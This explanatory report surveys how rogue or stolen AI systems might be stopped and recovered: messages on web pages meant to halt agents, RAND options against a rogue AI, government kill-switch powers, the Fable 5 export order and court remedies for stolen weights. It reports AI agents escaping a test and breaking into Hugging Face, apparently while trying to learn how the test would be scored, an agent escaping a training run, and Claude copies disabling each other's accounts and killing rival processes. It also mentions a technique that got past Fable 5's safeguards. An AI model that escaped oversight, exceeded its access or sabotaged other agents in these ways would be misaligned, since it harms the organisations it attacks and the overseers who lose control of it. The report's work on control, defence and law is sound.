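| Message on the page | Average share of harmful runs stopped | Harmless tasks still completed |
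|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct order | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The middle column leaves out agents that refused the task before they saw the message. The last column covers only agents running GPT-5.2.

Results varied widely between models. AutoGuard stopped up to 98% of runs with one type of agent based on Grok-4.3, but on average the four messages stopped only 9% of runs with Google's Gemma 4. The messages also stopped far fewer runs when agents had been told to ignore such messages, an instruction that a thief could add in a minute. AutoGuard's average then fell to 16.4% and the direct order's to 7.7%.

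The harm to legitimate agents is a serious drawback for any website they visit. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by putting messages only on sensitive pages, such as account settings and bulk downloads. They also point out that developers are training agents to resist instructions hidden in web pages, because criminals use such instructions to hijack agents. If this training succeeds, it would make the websites' messages less effective too.

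KILLBENCH guarantees that every agent reads the message, so its figures are upper limits. Stopping a task also doesn't remove the copy from its host, and whoever runs it can start it again. These messages may therefore help protect a website, but they don't replace finding the host.

### Pulses, internet shutdowns and hunter AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) considers a far worse case, in which an AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the US government. It examines only measures with global reach that the United States could conceivably take quickly and alone.

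The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse creates sudden voltages in wires, which can destroy electronics. Each explosion's pulse would exceed three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land at that strength would take about 150 explosions. Even then, the damage is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be similarly shielded.

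The pulse could do more harm to power grids, which people also need. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that cutting power to particular data centres would probably be better if anyone knew which ones to target.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but harder to achieve than it sounds. One approach is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that tell traffic where to go. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all would have to act together.

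Another option is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States and the other three in allied countries, so this is politically easier. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. A capable AI could also store the numerical addresses and not use names.

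Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks join, and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling only the 10 or 20 busiest exchange points and some major cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through by other routes. Whichever method governments chose, the copies would keep running on their host computers, and people would have to organise removing them without the internet.

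Vermeer's third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread through the same computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because governments could run a hunter on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But the tools are speculative, and an AI with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might itself escape control.

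SecurityWeek reports that in a recent Anthropic experiment, three copies of one Claude model, each assigned to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival processes. Agents can evidently already do some of the work of finding and disabling rogue copies, but these three chose their own targets and were wrong about their rivals' motives.

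### Choosing a response before the cause is known

Few incidents would justify drastic measures. Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response for incidents of increasing severity. For an AI that deliberately resists control, the first class consists of closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using defensive AI. The second adds shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. In the third, governments shut down power and industrial production and accept catastrophic damage, because the alternative may be extinction.

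In an accident, such as many agents driving each other into a harmful spiral, breaking the connections between the agents may end the problem. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. Companies and regulators could install these now with little political opposition. However, an intelligent opponent would adapt to a fixed rule and might leave dormant clones that restart once the restrictions are lifted, so responding to one requires human decisions and continued checking.

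This division is useful, but applying it requires knowing what kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher's framework does not cover detection or verification. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would have been hard to classify in its first days. The agents behaved like hostile intruders, but investigators later found that they were mainly trying to learn how a test would be scored.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise run four times with different groups, who played senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. A week later in the story, the officials learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread worldwide.

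Participants who suspected that China was responsible wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, perhaps over Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI wanted China's urgent help to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so a wrong guess in the first week might have made the right response impossible in the second. About two-thirds of the 50 or so participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, and the exercise can't predict what a real government would do. But it shows a practical need for investigators who can quickly establish where an agent came from and whether anyone is directing it.

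The groups also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Participants wanted to switch off only the most dangerous robots and control systems, but they thought the government had little ability to do so. It would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of which are abroad.

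## Government power to order a shutdown

If the owner of a dangerous AI system is slow or unwilling to stop it, a government can order the owner to act, provided the law gives it that power. In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would create such a power, and the Commerce Department has already used export controls to force two AI models offline. In the European Union, the AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a model or take it off the market.

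| | AI Kill Switch Act (not yet law) | Commerce Department letter | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Commerce Department alone | European Commission |
| Finding needed | A "covered incident" has happened | An unacceptable risk that the item will reach a hostile military's intelligence service | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
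| Who can receive an order | Companies with very large hosted models | Any company whose exports fall under the rules | Any provider of a general-purpose model in the EU |
| Speed | As soon as practicable | 90 minutes in the June 2026 case | No fixed deadline, and usually at least ten working days to respond first |
| Appeal | To the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a federal appeals court within 60 days | Lawsuit on limited grounds | EU courts, within about two months |

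Under all three, the company normally has to obey while it appeals.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to keep the technical means to stop their own models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so. The government would not be able to shut down the models directly, according to Anadolu Agency.

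The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft that Lieu published, uses two thresholds to cover only the largest developers. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at current US cloud prices. If those prices halved, a model would need twice as much computing to meet this threshold. The company must also offer the technology to others over the internet or in a similar way, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would have to update the definitions of both the system and the company within 90 days and then every year, so the thresholds could change.

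A covered company would need to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the model down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

DHS could give an order once it had determined that a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. A covered incident occurs when somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or when the system hides its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism. It also occurs when the system causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage through conduct its developer or operator didn't intend, or when it enters a "loss-of-control scenario", meaning it pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for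 example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights.

That last definition is much wider than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Only one of the four triggers requires harm. Read literally, the bill might let DHS intervene when a hospital's scheduling agent ignored an instruction. DHS would have many occasions to intervene, but its orders would have to be proportionate to the incident, so it couldn't lawfully shut down a whole model over a small fault.

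A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. A mistaken order could stay in force for a week before DHS had to respond, unless a court stepped in. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations could cost $2 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that barely met the revenue threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days.

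Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. House Democrats had just elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in January.

### Whether it would have covered the July incident

Whether the bill would cover the internal research model behind most of July's activity depends first on the meaning of "such technology". A covered company must offer "such technology" to others and earn $500 million from "such technology". If the phrase means each model separately, the bill would not cover the research model, because nobody could buy it. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill roughly this way.

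But on that reading, every new model would also be exempt at first, because it would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, couldn't qualify before 2027. It makes little sense for a kill switch requirement to exempt the newest models. The better reading is that OpenAI qualifies through its products as a whole, and its duties then cover any of its systems that meet the $100 million threshold, released or not.

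The exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is a bigger obstacle, because ExploitGym, the evaluation the agents were working on, was a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Hugging Face's servers were not a controlled environment, so DHS could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could reply that an agent still working on its assigned test is still in testing, wherever it is. A court could accept either argument. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test. The September incident would be easier to bring under the bill, because that agent escaped from a training run.

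Even if the bill had applied, DHS would probably have been too late. A company has 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. OpenAI and Hugging Face linked their investigations on 20 July, so a report could have arrived as late as 4 August. By then OpenAI had shut down the model family and found the last checkpoint. The power would matter more if a company knew about an escape and refused to stop the model.

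A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would apply more directly to research. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". That could cover a model still in the laboratory, but a break-in at one company might not meet that high standard.

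### The order to Anthropic

The Commerce Department acted under existing law in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards.

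Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

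The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the bypass had revealed a few minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

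Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also reports that every model the company tested, including several of its older ones, could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that researchers at Commerce's own AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is right, the order kept attackers from using one product but left them with the ability that worried the government.

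The shutdown ended in stages. On 26 June Commerce let a group of approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Public access to Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to future models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

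HSF Kramer concludes that negotiating with regulators may work better than suing them. That is sensible advice for a company whose product is offline, but negotiating does not settle whether such an order is lawful, so the next company will face the same uncertainty.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

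The letter cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets Commerce require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for concern about that risk. But the second power concerns particular countries, so it is hard to see how it justifies cutting off a civilian user in Canada.

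Both powers also require an export. If Anthropic sent its weights abroad, that would clearly be one. US law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so letting a foreign engineer handle the weights could count too. Ordinary users, however, receive only the model's answers, not its weights.

Rozenshtein suggests that the models' answers might themselves be controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working code for a cyberattack could arguably qualify. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help to build.

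Commerce could also argue that access gives the technology away a little at a time, because a foreign laboratory could use a chatbot's answers for distillation. The Harvard essay has a good reply. Export law distinguishes source code, which programmers write, from object code, the version a computer runs. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with much work, partly reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot's answers an export.

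Commerce's own past statements are the biggest weakness in its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it published opinions that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied on them widely. In a 2016 rule it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce regulate foreigners' remote use of items already under export control. The vote suggests that House members thought Commerce lacked this power, but a vote in one chamber doesn't settle what existing law means. The bill, still pending at the end of June, would give Commerce more power over Chinese companies that rent controlled chips in other countries. To regulate remote use of a model, Commerce would still have to show that the model itself was a controlled item.

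The government could instead have tried sanctions law, which already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the use of that law against "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

Commerce has a plausible claim to authority over model weights and a weak one over ordinary use of a hosted model. A court may never rule on the June order. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government withdrew the order a week later, which left little for a judge to cancel. US export law also exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual rules for court review, so a challenger generally has to prove that the department exceeded its powers or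 violated the Constitution.

### Checking users' nationality

The June order became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Blocking foreign internet addresses wouldn't have been enough, since the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Checking passports wouldn't always have worked either, because lawful permanent residents didn't count as foreign. Many people also use Claude through another company's product, so Anthropic may know the company but not the user.

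HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic then changed its privacy policy so it could collect citizenship and nationality data, "presumably" because of the order, but the evidence for that link is thin. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* dates the policy change to 8 June, four days before the order, and traces the identity checks to an age-verification plan. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, an Anthropic employee said the checks had nothing to do with the two models.

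The clause quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* covers images of identity documents and the information on them, such as a date of birth, but doesn't mention nationality. A passport shows nationality, so Anthropic could end up with that information whatever its reason for asking for the document.

The policy would be of limited help if the government repeated the order, because it applies only to consumer accounts and not to business customers or developers, according to Anthropic's *Summary of changes to our Privacy Policy* (2026). Checking everyone would also mean storing identity documents for hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's count, and that collection would be very valuable to thieves.

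Commerce used a more practical method for the partial reopening on 26 June. It approved particular organisations and exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to inspect individual passports. This works for a specialised tool with few customers, but not for a public chatbot. To keep a public chatbot from foreign spies, the government probably has to choose between weak checks and no public access.

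### The EU's power to withdraw a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. For a model that runs on its maker's computers, a recall would presumably mean cutting off existing customers in the EU.

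The Commission has wide discretion over when to do this, but the procedure suits a lasting problem better than an emergency. The Commission can first hold a formal dialogue with the company and make any of the company's promises binding. A company that ignores a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

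Withdrawal affects only the EU market. The developer could keep running the same model in a data centre in Texas, for its own research or for American customers. If an internal model were attacking other companies from that data centre, the Commission could threaten the developer's European sales but couldn't directly order a shutdown.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after agents from both companies had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't cover these incidents because it exempts research.

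The exemption covers research, testing and development before a provider puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI's internal research model seems to fit it, and the Commission can't withdraw a model that was never on the market. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial that gathers data outside the laboratory. The incident involved Hugging Face's real servers, but OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox, so this exclusion may not apply.

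The Commission has a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that also took part in the attack. Once a provider markets a model powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, it must assess and reduce the risks from the model's development as well as its use. It must also secure the model and report serious incidents. OpenAI reportedly gave GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved organisations at first, in late June, and its agents reached the internet on 8 July. The outcome may therefore depend on when OpenAI began offering the model in the EU.

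### Duties to provide a means of stopping

In 2024, two years before Lieu's bill, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required a shutdown capability, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 also used a $100 million threshold. Developers would have needed the ability to halt both a model's training and its use before they began training it, so the bill covered unreleased models more clearly than the AI Kill Switch Act does.

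SB 53, which California adopted in 2025, contains no such duty. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

Congress may limit the requirements that states can add. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list doesn't clearly cover a duty to build an off switch, but developers would probably argue that it does. Lieu wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

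The EU's AI Act has a separate rule for high-risk systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure or screen job applicants. The maker must design them so that the person supervising the system can bring it to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. This gives the power to stop the system to its user, who is more likely than an EU official to notice a problem in time.

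China's 2023 rules for generative AI services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and report to the authorities. Regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. The rules mostly cover what chatbots generate for the public. They exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China, so they would not cover a purely internal research model.

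### Arguments over government kill switches

Critics who fear misuse of this power can point to the June order. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This doesn't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic, because the Amazon research was real and Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had responded to it. But the government issued the order in a private letter that didn't explain its reasons, so outsiders had no good way to judge its motives.

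Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for the order, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed it and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the administration's voluntary process for reviewing new models. Such a threat can change what companies release even if the government never issues an order that a court could examine.

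The usual reply is that a proper statute would prevent this. Anthropic itself took that view on the day of the order, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. The AI Kill Switch Act partly meets this standard, with defined triggers, a report to Congress and court review.

It would still leave the first decision, and the first appeal, to an official whom the president can fire at will. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who can order a shutdown, what it covers and when it is justified. For this bill, their criticism is most convincing on when a shutdown is justified. Congress could answer much of it by requiring some actual or imminent harm before DHS can shut down a whole model, and by making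 DHS publish at least a summary of its reasons.

Another worry is that the switch itself could cause a disaster, as the title of a Washington Examiner opinion piece claims, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). A hostile state might, for instance, take over the switch and cut off a model that hospitals and power companies rely on. The bill reduces this danger by giving DHS no connection to companies' servers, so an attacker who broke into DHS could at most send a false order. A false order is still a real risk if companies expect to have only 90 minutes to comply. To guard against one, DHS could sign its orders cryptographically, and companies could confirm them by telephone. An attacker who broke into a company could misuse its internal controls with or without the bill, because a developer needs those controls anyway.

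Shutdowns also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Legion's lawsuit is one example, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that losing the models weakened the cyber defences of US allies. Supporters of the bill can answer that it favours smaller steps and would have DHS consider the effect on critical infrastructure. Moving customers to an earlier model should work fairly well for people asking a chatbot questions, but it may not work for an agent halfway through a task that the earlier model can't do. Companies that depend on one model therefore need their own fallback.

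A kill switch could also create false confidence. OpenAI expected its automatic stop to work in September, and it didn't. The bill would have DHS check that a company had obeyed an order, but it doesn't expressly require anyone to test the switch beforehand. The bill also applies only to companies that meet its thresholds, and even they can't stop copies of their weights on other people's computers.

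Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, defends the bill in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) by arguing that no law now guarantees that the biggest developers can shut down their models. That is a good reason to require a switch even if it can't reach every copy, since many of the most capable models run only on computers that their makers own or rent. DHS could make the switch more trustworthy by requiring unannounced drills in which a company must stop a running model while inspectors time it.

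## Getting an AI system back through the courts

A government order can shut an AI system down, but it doesn't return the system to its owner or pay for any damage. Without going to court, owners can remotely lock their stolen robot, revoke an agent's passwords, or ask a host to remove a copy of a model. But if someone refuses to hand over a robot, or a host refuses to search its servers, the owner needs a court order or police with a warrant.

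### Suing for a stolen machine

An owner who finds a stolen robot in the street can generally take it back as long as they use no force. Breaking into a warehouse to get it would risk a charge of trespass or burglary. The owner can instead sue for the return of the robot itself, an action many US states call replevin. The owner has to show a better right to the robot than the holder has. If the robot may disappear before trial, a judge can order a sheriff to seize it before then. The owner usually posts a bond before the seizure to cover the holder's losses if the claim fails.

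Someone who unknowingly buys a stolen robot normally has to give it up, even after paying full price, because a thief has no ownership to sell. The buyer may be able to keep the robot if the original owner parted with it willingly. Suppose a fraudster pays for a robot with a bad cheque and resells it to an honest buyer. That buyer can generally keep it under the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law on business transactions that US states have adopted with local changes. The original owner then has to pursue the fraudster for the money.

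### Repossession and remote locks

A company that borrows money to buy robots or AI chips often pledges them as security for the loan. If it stops paying, the lender can take the machines or leave them in place and "render equipment unusable", according to New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code (New York State Senate, *Secured Party's Right to Take Possession after Default*). The lender can do either without a court order if it avoids a "breach of the peace", which usually means force, threats or a confrontation. Most creditors prefer repossession, according to Lumen Learning's *Rights of Creditor on Default and Disposition after Repossession*.

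The code's definition of "equipment" excludes consumer goods, so the rule on disabling covers a factory's robot but not a family's. The section doesn't mention remote commands, but a remote lock involves less confrontation than many methods courts have accepted. NCS Credit describes a Michigan appeal in which the court found that a landlord had not breached the peace by changing the locks on a tenant's building. By analogy, a lender has a good argument that locking an idle robot doesn't breach the peace, but not if the robot is holding a heavy load over someone when the lender stops it.

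Some states have stricter rules for cars. California requires dealers who finance the cars they sell to give a final warning at least 48 hours before they stop a car from starting, and to let the driver restart it for 24 hours in an emergency. A lender that can disable a data centre's chips could sensibly do the same, since the borrower's customers may need time to save their work.

Anyone who sends a disabling command also needs permission to access the machine. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids unauthorised access and allows some victims to sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) cites a 2021 case in which a customer sued Porsche over a remote software update that unintentionally damaged cars. The court found that the customer had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires, but this didn't establish that Porsche was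 liable. A lender's best protection is a contract that expressly permits it to lock the machine. Before locking a robot reported stolen, a maker should check that the person asking owns it.

### Forfeiture of smuggled chips

The US government can seize illegally exported AI chips and ask a court to transfer ownership to the government, which is called forfeiture. Prosecutors can seek forfeiture as part of a criminal sentence or bring a civil case against the goods themselves, which doesn't require a conviction. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had seized more than $50 million of Nvidia hardware and cash in one smuggling investigation.

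Forfeiture takes the chips from the smuggler, who is often their legal owner. It doesn't return them to Nvidia, which has already sold them and been paid. If the government seizes chips that a thief stole from a data centre, the data centre could defend its ownership in court under some forfeiture laws. Under others, including one that covers illegal exports, it may have to ask officials, who can choose whether to return them.

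### Stolen weights as trade secrets

The owner of stolen weights mainly needs a court order that stops other people from using or sharing them. In the United States, the most promising basis for this is trade-secret law, which protects information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, provided the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights kept on guarded servers fit this description well, unlike weights the owner has published for anyone to download.

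If a thief is likely to hide or copy the weights after learning of a lawsuit, the owner can ask a federal court to order a seizure without telling the thief first. GovInfo's official text of *§ 1836. Civil proceedings* allows this "only in extraordinary circumstances". The owner must show that an ordinary order would fail, and must describe what officers should seize and where it is. Federal officers carry out the seizure without the owner's help, and the court keeps the material and holds a hearing within seven days. Anyone who suffers a wrongful seizure can claim damages.

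Most people capable of stealing a model would have strong computer skills. IPWatchdog's *Ex Parte Seizures* (2021) advises applicants to emphasise such skills in a defendant, because a skilled defendant may be able to hide or spread the secret quickly.

The procedure works much better for seizing a hard drive from a former employee's flat than for seizing a rented server. The court can order a seizure only from someone who probably took the secret improperly and has "actual possession" of the property. A cloud provider that unknowingly rented out the server possesses it but hasn't stolen anything. The Senate committee that reported on the law in 2016 explained that the possession requirement protects such server operators. The owner must therefore seek an ordinary restraining order against the customer and ask the provider to cooperate.

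Suing a company that hired the thief is also difficult. A federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses xAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Evidence that an employee took a file to a new job may not be enough to win an order against the new employer.

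Publication can end trade secret protection. If a thief posts the weights online and thousands of people download them, the thief is still liable, but a court may find that the weights are no longer secret. The owner would then have little claim against someone who downloads them a month later.

### Copyright notices and the LLaMA leak

A copyright takedown notice is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit. Under US law, a website that removes material promptly after a proper notice keeps its protection from liability for what its users upload. The user who posted it can send a counter-notice, and the site then normally restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

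In February 2023, Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to download them through a peer-to-peer network, where users copy files directly from each other. Meta tried to stop the spread by sending copyright notices to hosting sites, and GitHub removed a small program that fetched the weights. The weights kept circulating because the network had no central host that could remove them. That July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

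A copyright notice also depends on somebody owning a copyright in the weights, which is doubtful in the United States. Copyright protects original work by a human author, and no human chooses the individual numbers in a trained model. Developers can argue that people select the training data and design the training process, and that copyright also covers computer programs. But selecting the data creatively might give the developer a copyright only in the collection, not in the numbers a program calculates from it.

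No US court appears to have settled the question. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The applicant had named a machine as an image's only author, so the court didn't have to decide how much human choice copyright requires. A takedown notice is still a useful first step, because a site risks less by removing a file than by keeping it. But relying on copyright alone is risky, since an uploader who sends a counter-notice could force the owner to defend the claim in court.

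### Orders to delete a model

US regulators have made companies delete models before. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum settled a case with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which alleged that the company had misled users about its use of face recognition. Everalbum had to delete photos from deactivated accounts and the models it had developed with users' photos. The FTC has since obtained similar terms from other companies.

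A court could order a thief, or a business that bought stolen weights, to delete them. The order should cover compressed, merged and further-trained versions, since otherwise the defendant could delete the original file and keep using an altered copy. Distilled models, which are trained on the original model's answers, are a harder case because they contain none of the owner's weights. The owner would have to argue that the defendant made the new model by misusing a trade secret, and the defendant might reply that it only used answers available to any customer.

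Everalbum was an identifiable company with an obvious reason to comply, but a thief may lie about keeping a copy. A court can demand a sworn statement and let an expert inspect the defendant's computers, and the owner can keep testing the defendant's public services for marks planted in the model. These measures would not reveal a copy on a drive that the defendant has unplugged and hidden.

### Why owners can't hack back

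Owning a model doesn't give anyone the right to enter the computer it runs on. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) protects the computer, which belongs to the host or the host's customer, so the model's owner would normally break the law by accessing it, even to delete their own file. The Act exempts authorised police and intelligence work but not self-defence by victims. But if the host agrees, the owner can lawfully help remove the copy.

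An owner might train a model to crash when it reads a secret phrase. If the model is stolen and put on a public website, the owner can usually send it that phrase as any user could. But doing so could be a crime, even though the website accepts messages from everyone, because the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) forbids intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation by sending it a command.

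Members of Congress tried to loosen this rule in 2017 and again in 2019 by introducing the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which never passed. The bill would have let victims enter an attacker's computer for limited purposes after notifying the FBI.

The best reason to let an owner act without a warrant is speed, since a self-copying model can keep spreading while the owner waits for one. The owner probably also knows more than the police about how its model behaves and where its files are likely to be.

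But the owner may be wrong about what it has found. The suspicious address could belong to a hospital whose server the agent is using as a relay, and deleting files there might interrupt patient care or destroy evidence. Tests for copies also sometimes give false matches, so a general right to delete suspected copies would sometimes let one company destroy another's legitimate work. It would be better to have a judge available at short notice who could authorise police to remove copies with the owner's technical help, as courts have already done for botnets.

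### A stolen robot and stolen weights

Suppose a factory traces a stolen robot to a warehouse, and an AI company traces a stolen model to a rented server. Each has good evidence and is in the same country as the warehouse or server it found.

| | Robot in a warehouse | Weights on a rented server |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The robot's device key answers the maker from the warehouse's network | A website's answers match secret prompts, and its address belongs to a cloud provider |
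| First step | Lock the robot | Ask the provider to save the evidence and suspend the server |
| Urgent court order | A sheriff seizes the robot | The customer must stop using the weights, and the provider must reveal its records |
| Likely difficulty | The warehouse says it bought the robot honestly | The customer used a false name and doesn't answer the lawsuit |
| Remedy | The factory gets the robot back | The provider deletes the copy |
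| Possible remaining loss | Data copied from the robot | Any number of other copies |

The factory has a fairly simple case. It shows the judge the purchase invoice and the result of the key check, and the warehouse has to seek a refund from whoever sold it the robot. The factory then changes any passwords stored on the robot and puts it back to work.

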